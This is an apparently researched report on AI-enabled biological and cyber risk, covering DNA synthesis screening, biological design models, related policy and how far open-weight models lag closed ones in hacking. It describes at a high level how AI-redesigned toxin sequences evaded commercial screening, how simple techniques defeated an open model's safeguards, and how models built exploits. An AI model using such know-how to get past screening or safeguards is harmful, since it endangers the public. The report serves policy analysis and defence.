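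Trained scientists may be the people to watch, rather than novices. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could cut them off because Claude is a hosted model. A working scientist may already have the hands-on skill that Active Site's participants lacked, as well as access to a laboratory and the ability to spot a wrong answer. The lack of these seems to have limited the models' usefulness to novices. No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists with this sort of laboratory work.

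There are several reasons to expect a repeat of the novice trial to have a different result. Better models and specialised biology software can correct mistakes such as wrong sequences and wrong materials. People are also getting more practice at using AI, and the models scored higher on their own than the novices using them did, which shows how much of the available help the novices missed. A system that watched through a camera and commented as the user worked might also teach some of what participants learned from videos.

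Modest improvements at each step could greatly raise completion rates. In the 20-step example, raising the chance of success at each step from 90% to 95% would raise the chance of finishing from 12% to 36%. Such a jump is hard to foresee from tests of single steps because the change at each step looks small.

Laboratory trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, but the results came out in February 2026, after Anthropic had published the system card for Opus 4.6. A developer would have to delay each release for months to wait for such a trial, or else rely on written tests, planning exercises and older laboratory results.

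## Biological design models and the screening of DNA orders

The AI models in the laboratory trials gave advice that a person had to act on. A *biological design model* produces the design itself, such as the sequence of a new protein, and anyone can download many of these models for free. The design is only text, and turning it into a molecule usually takes DNA, which most laboratories order from a company. Some developers have tried to limit misuse by leaving dangerous organisms out of a model's training data, but they lose control of the model once people have downloaded it. Many DNA companies check what their customers order, and they can keep doing so after the models have spread.

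### What a design model learns and produces

DNA is a chain of four chemical units called *nucleotides*, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. The AI model Evo 2 handles these letters much as a chatbot handles words. Arc Institute, a research non-profit in Palo Alto, developed it with the chip company NVIDIA and released it in February 2025. According to NVIDIA, the model was trained on about 9 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life, thirty times as many as the first Evo, and can process about a million at once.

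During training the model repeatedly predicts the next letter in a stretch of real DNA, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the correct letter more likely. Afterwards it can give a probability to any sequence. If pᵢ is the probability of letter i given all the letters before it, a sequence of n letters has the probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Evolution has weeded out most sequences that don't work, so a low P is a warning sign. Researchers compare P for a healthy gene with P for the same gene after a mutation, and a sharp drop suggests the mutation is harmful. They can also generate a new gene or a small genome by having the model add one likely letter at a time. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* compares the model with AlphaFold, which learned how proteins fold from thousands of known structures.

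Protein design models usually start with the folded shape, because it largely determines what a protein can attach to. The well-known program RFdiffusion proposes a shape that should fit a chosen target, such as a receptor involved in a disease. Another program then looks for a chain of amino acids, the units of a protein, that would fold into this shape. Most of the resulting candidates fail in the laboratory.

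Whole genomes are harder to test. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* notes that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive. But some teams manage it. In August 2026, Stanford researchers reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus that infects bacteria. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) calls this the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature.

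### Evo 2's missing viruses

Arc Institute released Evo 2's parameters, code and training data, so it had to put any safeguard in place beforehand. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* explains that the team left pathogens of humans and other complex organisms out of the data and made sure the model would not return productive answers about them. NVIDIA describes a narrower exclusion, covering only viruses that infect *eukaryotes*, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Viruses that infect bacteria remained in the training data.

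The reasoning is that a model can learn only the patterns in its data, and that little of what it learns from cells carries over to human viruses. The developers' own tests supported this. Evo 2's probabilities had no relation to how well mutated proteins from human viruses worked, although they were informative for many other proteins. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, an outside study of the exclusion, found that filtering the data was not enough by itself to secure an open model.

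Arc could train a better-protected version, but nobody would have to switch to it. The exclusion also applies to every user, so a vaccine researcher who downloads Evo 2 gets as little help with human viruses as anyone else.

It was still a cheap precaution, and it may put off people who lack the expertise to get round it. It was also more than many developers do. Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities that AI developers often release biological models without even a basic safety assessment. (Some developers of language models have filtered their training text in the same way.)

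### How a company screens an order

A laboratory that needs a gene can send the sequence to a supplier, which makes and ships the DNA. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call this step the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material. For a long time, hardly anyone checked the orders. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier without adequate vetting. Suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s, and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, drew up a common procedure.

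The American rules of 2024, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) summarised for suppliers, asked a company to do six things.

1. Compare each order with a database of *sequences of concern*, meaning stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
2. If there is a match, check that the customer is legitimate. A vaccine laboratory has good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus, so the match alone doesn't settle the matter.
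3. Report the order to the authorities if it may be illegitimate.
4. Keep records of orders, which investigators may need later.
5. Protect its computers and data from intruders.
6. State publicly, or to the customer and the agency funding the work, that it does all this.

British guidance asks for more information about customers. Suppliers must verify the customer's identity for every order and ask for updated details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For some organisms they must also ask for proof that the customer is legally allowed to have the sequence.

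These checks on customers have a large advantage over removing data from a model, because a virologist with a good reason can get the DNA and someone without one can be refused, even if both used the same software to design it.

### The 2025 test of screening software

A database of known threats is useful only if a dangerous order resembles something in it. Design models can alter a protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function, so researchers at Microsoft checked whether screening software would still recognise the altered sequence.

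They began in 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, worked with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the protein designer David Baker. They used AI to produce altered versions of the genetic code for a known toxin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed, according to The Tech (2025). Greg McKelvey, then responsible for biosecurity at the National Security Council, saw the paper at the workshop and suggested that they probably shouldn't distribute it. (He later co-wrote the RAND paper that disputes the importance of tacit knowledge.)

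A much larger test appeared in Science in October 2025. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used open-source software to redesign proteins known to be dangerous. They created more than 75,000 variants and tested them against four commercial screening systems, as heise online's *Study* reports. The systems missed thousands of them. The team then worked with the screening providers to update the threat databases and adjust the software. In a second trial, the systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec.

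The improvement was greatest among the variants that Wittmann and colleagues thought more likely to work like the original protein. These variants matter most because a toxin that no longer functions is harmless. But the team sorted the variants using computer predictions and did not make the proteins for this test, so it is unclear how many of the missed sequences would have been dangerous, or how many of the detected ones would have been harmless.

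The team did not publish the most sensitive data and methods. Researchers who want them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that works on DNA screening. IBBIS checks who they are and why they need the material. This selected access protects information that could not be recalled after publication.

Schneier's premises fit the start of this episode. The design software was open source, nobody could withdraw it, and it defeated an existing safeguard. The screening companies nevertheless restored the safeguard by updating their own software, which they could do without changing anybody's copy of the design tools. The researchers also kept the details secret while they worked on a repair, so in this case defenders did use the time that secrecy gave them.

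A 3% miss rate at a DNA supplier is also less alarming than the same rate in a chatbot's refusals, because a chatbot user can often rephrase a refused request with little risk. A DNA order includes a customer's name and delivery address, and the supplier may report a suspicious order to the FBI. This deterrent depends on suppliers checking identities and reporting what they find, which the test did not cover.

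### What screening misses

The patched software still checks orders for resemblance to known threats. One scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting which newly invented proteins are dangerous would be a significant future challenge. That requires software to estimate what a protein does, which is much harder than detecting a resemblance.

Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without degrading their function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes it as a proof of concept for making DNA suppliers more confident about what they ship. A supplier could use the mark to identify where a design came from, but the absence of a mark would prove little, since other tools don't add one.

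By 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders voluntarily, but Mehta and Hopkins found that smaller ones were inconsistent. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests.

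Suppose that 80% of suppliers screened orders and that 90% of those did it well. A malicious customer who picked a supplier at random would face a competent check 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers were careless could avoid competent checks entirely. This is why Sentinel Bio also aims to keep outsiders uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. It is also the best argument for making screening compulsory, because the last few suppliers to adopt it matter far more than their market share suggests.

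Benchtop synthesizers make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Manufacturers can build screening into new machines, but older ones are already in use. Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, suggest updating the older machines' software where possible, or having institutions check requests before the machines run them. They would allow exemptions for machines near the end of their lives.

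Customers may also split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Peresson and Stadler recommend examining each sequence and also looking for suspicious patterns in who orders what and when. Such patterns are easier to spot if companies and countries share information about customers. Mehta and Hopkins warn that growing mistrust between the United States and China makes such sharing harder.

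Screening also cannot catch people who never order DNA. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in Science, cites Gigi Gronvall at Johns Hopkins, who says there are many ways to modify DNA without making it from scratch. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

A designer who does get the DNA still has to do the laboratory work, which defeated most of the novices in Active Site's trial.

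### The law at the end of 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework within 90 days, so the policy was 15 months late.

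The table compares the two sets of rules. The dates and lengths for 2024 come from *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The details for 2026 come from NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
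| Shortest order that suppliers must screen | 200 nucleotides at first, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mainly the supplier's own statement | The standards agency NIST tests the screeners, and the government lists approved suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules for their sale | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
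| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and screeners |
| Planned date for full effect | October 2026 | October 2027 |

The new policy is clearly stronger on verification than the one it replaced. NIST will also try to fool the screeners and suppliers, which should show whether they can do what they promise. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But the new policy delayed the 50-nucleotide limit by about a year, and NIST's work depends on available funding. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but was unsure that NIST would get enough funding for so much work in so little time.

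The policy's largest gap is private buyers. An estimated 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that nothing requires them to, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy also covers only new benchtop machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back old ones. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he told Science that split orders remain a weakness.

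Congress could extend screening to the whole market. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has a similar aim. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

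The industry supports legislation. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA. Responsible suppliers have an interest in legislation because they currently compete with firms that skip the checks. Mehta and Hopkins add that large companies can comply more easily than small ones, so badly written rules might protect large companies from competition. They suggest clear public standards and more independent screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

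The European Union has no binding screening rule in force, but the European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. National laws don't fill the gap in the meantime. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that France, for example, has added synthetic sequences to its list of controlled pathogens and toxins but has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

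Peresson and Stadler cite a RAND Europe analysis that estimates the benefit of a compulsory EU screening rule at €4.6 billion a year, or about €6 in avoided losses for every euro spent, compared with €193 million a year for voluntary measures. Both totals depend on how likely a deliberate outbreak is and how often screening would prevent it, and there is very little evidence on either.

The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance covers suppliers, users and makers of benchtop machines. Mehta and Hopkins reported in October 2026 that it was still voluntary. China has no national guidance, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen orders.

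American rules can also affect some foreign suppliers. Buyers in the United States purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and a foreign company that wants their business would have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think American regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would require a law covering the whole American market, but the November policy binds only buyers with federal funding.

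### General-purpose models that design proteins

A rule aimed only at specialised biological models needs a clear line between them and other AI, and that line became harder to draw during 2026. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes tests of an OpenAI model before its release in June, with the filters for dangerous biology requests turned off. The general-purpose model could reproduce published biological AI tools and carry out protein design work.

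On 24 November OpenAI reported laboratory results for proteins designed with its GPT-6 models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the models design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original RFdiffusion paper reported a success rate of 19%, though in a separate experiment.

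In the second experiment, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. For six *nanobodies* (small antibody fragments), 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound to their targets. OpenAI also compared its models with RFdiffusion on MotifBench, a computer test in which models design proteins with specified structural features. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal model scored well above it, at 43.7% against 27.8%, but those designs had not been tested in a laboratory.

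Many useful medicines attach to a target, and these results don't show that GPT-6 could design a weapon. GPT-6.2 also still needed specialised models in the first experiment. But restricting only programs trained on biological data would already miss a model that can do much of the same work. A rule based on a model's tested abilities would cover both kinds. It would be harder to administer, because somebody would have to update the tests and decide which results are worrying.

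Leaving out training data would probably also be less effective for a general-purpose model. Evo 2 learned from genomes, so its developers could remove a well-defined set of them. A general-purpose model also learns biology from papers and textbooks, and can write programs to fill in what it lacks. Removing all of that would make it much less useful for medicine.

OpenAI hosts GPT-6 and can monitor how people use it, which Arc cannot do with Evo 2. But some users get around the controls on hosted models. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic, in the threat assessment that described the scientists it had blocked, linked significant dual-use research to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls".

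A DNA supplier can screen an order without knowing which model produced the design, or whether the customer used one at all, but it needs software that can recognise what the newest models produce. NTI therefore wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences as well as familiar ones.

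## Open-weight models and how long a capability stays restricted

A DNA company can refuse an order no matter which model designed the sequence. No supplier can block a cyberattack in the same way, so more depends on who can get the model. Schneier's first premise is that everyone can already get equivalents of the restricted models. This is true only if the *lag*, the time between a capability first appearing in a restricted model and appearing in an open-weight one, is close to zero. Several groups measured the lag for hacking skills during 2026, and most of their estimates are between four and seven months.

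### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests with a separate filter, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the weights and run them on private machines. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the weights can often undo. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's tests of open models.

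A model can also become more capable after its weights are published. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October 2026, by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more *post-training*, the later stage of training that improves a model at particular kinds of task. Kimi's launch post reports gains in every domain. Moonshot had published K3's weights in July, so anyone else with enough computers could have attempted the same. A safety test before release therefore measures only what a model can do at the time, and the model may be able to do more a year later.

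The permanence has advantages too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and no provider can change or discontinue the model.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls the staged release "the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument". It delayed public access to the full model's capabilities by about nine months, or six if the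 graduates' copy was as good. The wave of fake text that OpenAI feared did not arrive in that time, so the episode shows that a delay is possible but gives little evidence of its value.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to selected researchers who had applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. A single dishonest or careless recipient could defeat the vetting, because every recipient held the complete file. Users of a hosted model don't receive the weights, so they have no copy to leak.

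Developers then began to publish strong models deliberately. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose results on mathematics and programming were close to those of OpenAI's o1. This was four months after OpenAI previewed o1 and less than seven weeks after it released the finished version in December. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one came close to o4-mini, a hosted model released that April, and ran on a single high-end AI chip.

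Kimi K3 is far bigger. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, three days before Schneier's essay appeared. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observed that K3 typically matched or trailed the leading American models on general tests. In *Import AI 465*, he also noted some brittleness, which made him suspect that Moonshot had tuned the model to the tests.

### AISI's estimate of four to seven months

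AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026, before it could test K3. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which test single skills such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. Of these tasks, 18 suit a technical person who is new to security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. AISI then matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar success rates and counted the months between their release dates.

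GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

Narrow tasks don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 had, which puts it almost seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier for hacking.

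The open models were cheaper to run. One attempt at the range, with a limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments), cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are advertised prices, which a company can set to win customers, so they only roughly indicate what the computing costs.

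AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It is also hard to tell whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. The ranges had no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results overstate what any model could do to a well-run network. However, AISI did not tune its setup to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

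The lag between a closed model and an open one can also be measured only after the open model has caught up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed, and no open model in the July study had matched them. The estimate of four to seven months therefore excluded the capabilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and AISI warned that the estimate did not predict when open models would acquire them.

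Estimates of the lag also depend on which abilities are tested. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months across a broad range of abilities, three months more than AISI found on narrow hacking tasks. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found that the best open models had lagged by an average of only four months since January 2026.

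### Testing the claim that Kimi K3 rivals the frontier

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together while its weights were still private, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week before Schneier's essay. One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is told about each flaw and earns credit for each stage it completes in turning the flaw into an attack. The last stage is a full exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The table combines the assessment with the more exact scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

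| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it six and seven times out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it, in April. The lag was therefore about three months if one completed run is enough, but K3 was not yet finishing most of its attempts.

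*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports similar results from running K3 on the company's own installation. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began doing so early in 2026. K3 made progress on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve looking for new flaws in real software, but did not solve any of them.

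Schneier wrote that K3's performance "rivals its U.S. competitors". That was fair for general tests but wrong for hacking, where the leading models could routinely do something K3 failed to do in all 41 attempts. One possible explanation is that Moonshot trained K3 partly on the answers of an American model whose filters block hacking advice. Schneier's estimate that any American lead is only a few months fits the measurements much better. But it partly conflicts with his first statement, because a lead of a few months means that the capability has not yet spread.

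An important limitation of the assessment is that the institutes measured the American models' full ability by switching off their filters, which ordinary users can't do. An attacker may well have found K3 more useful than stronger models that often refuse, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It still could not have supplied the full exploits. The assessment was also preliminary, and its overall rating of K3 rested on ExploitBench alone.

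Schneier also cited as evidence that Aisle had reproduced Mythos's flaw-finding with a smaller model. Aisle sells AI-powered security, and by June it was claiming to outperform Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A good harness can make up for some weakness in the model. How much depends on which parts of the work are left to the model, because recognising a flaw in a few hundred preselected lines of code is far easier than finding those lines among millions. A harness that helps a small model can usually help a large one too.

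### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

K3's failure to produce full exploits soon stopped being typical of open models. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and outscored Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai published the weights later that month.

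In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had announced in April that its Mythos Preview model had the same ability. They also reported that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

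A demonstration by Epoch AI makes Anthropic's account more credible. Mozilla's fixes for flaws in Firefox become public before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes, and it worked out the flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent Firefox releases. A victim would only have had to load a web page for an attacker to read files on their computer. The computing cost about $1,000. The task differs from ExploitBench, so the result does not show exactly how much GLM-5.3 had gained on K3, but it does appear to matter outside the laboratory.

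GLM-5.3 nevertheless remained behind the best closed models. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its score on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Results on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios were similar. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

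The most recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December. AISI ran both models on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On one, Doing Life, every machine has up-to-date antivirus protection. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this range in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With ten attempts each, these results show only that the models perform about equally. According to Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5*, a successful run with the Kimi model cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks.

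| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI, narrow tasks | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI, narrow tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Closed frontier on an index | Barry | 6–7 months |
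| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Mythos 5, June 2026 | AISI, three new ranges | 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. By then, the best closed models had advanced again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which has no deliberately planted way in. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Open-weight models still lagged on that capability in December.

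Each time somebody checked, open-weight models could match what the best closed models had been able to do about half a year earlier, but not what they could do at the time. The premise that equivalents are everywhere was therefore true only of the older capabilities.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A *fixed capability*, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, gets cheaper because developers keep discovering more efficient ways to train models. They choose better data, improve the model's structure and waste less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that these algorithmic gains reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. If a training run costs C₀ today, the same result *t* years later costs

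C = C₀ / 6ᵗ

A $100 million run would cost about $16.7 million after one year and $2.8 million after two, without any improvement in hardware. If a dollar also bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, the cost after two years would be about $1.4 million.

Only a few companies and governments can afford the run at $100 million, but thousands of organisations could afford it at $2.8 million. Fewer know how to do it, and the calculation leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection. The sixfold figure is also an average across many abilities, so the cost of a particular skill may fall faster or more slowly. Training on a stronger model's answers can lower the cost further, since the developer does not have to rediscover everything.

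Ordinary computers exceeded the export thresholds for supercomputers in much the same way. A restriction on an AI capability lasts only for a limited time, even if every developer keeps its weights secure and nobody releases an open-weight version.

The gap between open and closed models can persist for years even as costs fall, because the leading companies benefit from the same savings and can use them to build more capable models. Each individual capability still eventually becomes cheap. A policy that tries to keep the most dangerous current model out of the wrong hands is therefore more likely to succeed than one that tries to keep a particular capability rare permanently.

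### Who can run a downloaded model

Anybody can download Kimi K3, but few can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may use different ones. The recommended installation has at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. If each rents for $3 an hour, renting 64 costs $192 an hour, or about $1.7 million for a year of continuous use.

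Most people who want K3 will therefore pay a company that already runs it. AISI used outside providers for the open models it tested. Such a company can monitor its customers and cut them off, just as Moonshot could on its own servers. The protection is much weaker than for a closed model, because many companies can offer the same weights and a customer banned by one can try another. But hosting companies and the owners of large computers are easier to find than the millions of people who could store the weights.

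Size is less of a barrier to running some other models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at the same precision it needs about a ninth of K3's memory, and it was at least as good as K3 at hacking. Hardware costs mainly deter people with little money. A few hundred dollars an hour is affordable for a criminal group that expects to collect ransoms, and trivial for a government.

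Commey makes this distinction part of a mathematical model of release. An actor gains effective use at whichever comes earlier, the time T at which it obtains an adequate *substitute* by another route, or the time ℓ that it needs after a public release to get the model working:

effective use = min(T, ℓ)

The other routes include stealing the weights, buying access through a middleman and using a foreign competitor's model. Commey assumes an actor finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its chance of still lacking one after *t* years is e^(−λt). In the baseline, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After six months of restriction, 38% of sophisticated attackers and 30% of ordinary defenders would have found a substitute. Almost no attackers with few resources would have found one.

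Restriction delays the sophisticated attackers in this example, since 62% of them are still waiting after six months. It delays defenders somewhat more and casual attackers most of all. Commey chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each of the four release policies in the model, from hosted access to unrestricted publication, is best under some assumptions. The average lag is four to seven months, but delays vary widely between people. For example, a state that steals the weights doesn't need to wait for a release, but a teenager may have to wait until the model can run on a home computer.

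### Safeguards a developer can add before release

Any lasting protection for an open-weight model has to be in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used an automatic filter to remove documents about biological threats from the training text, much as Arc Institute left viruses out of Evo 2. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

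The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that was supplied along with the question, for example through a search engine. Filtering therefore limits what a user can learn from the model alone, but it does not stop the model from helping a user who already has the documents. These models were also small by the standards of 2026, and a larger one may be able to infer more of the missing knowledge.

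Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can identify and remove texts on how to enhance a pathogen, and most users will never miss them. Hacking skill is largely an understanding of software, which is the main thing many customers want. A developer can still decline to add specialised training in attacks, although Z.ai did not, or try to remove a specific ability at the end. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. The model still equalled Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges. Those ranges test a whole intrusion, so Moonshot may have weakened exploit-writing without much reducing the model's usefulness to an attacker.

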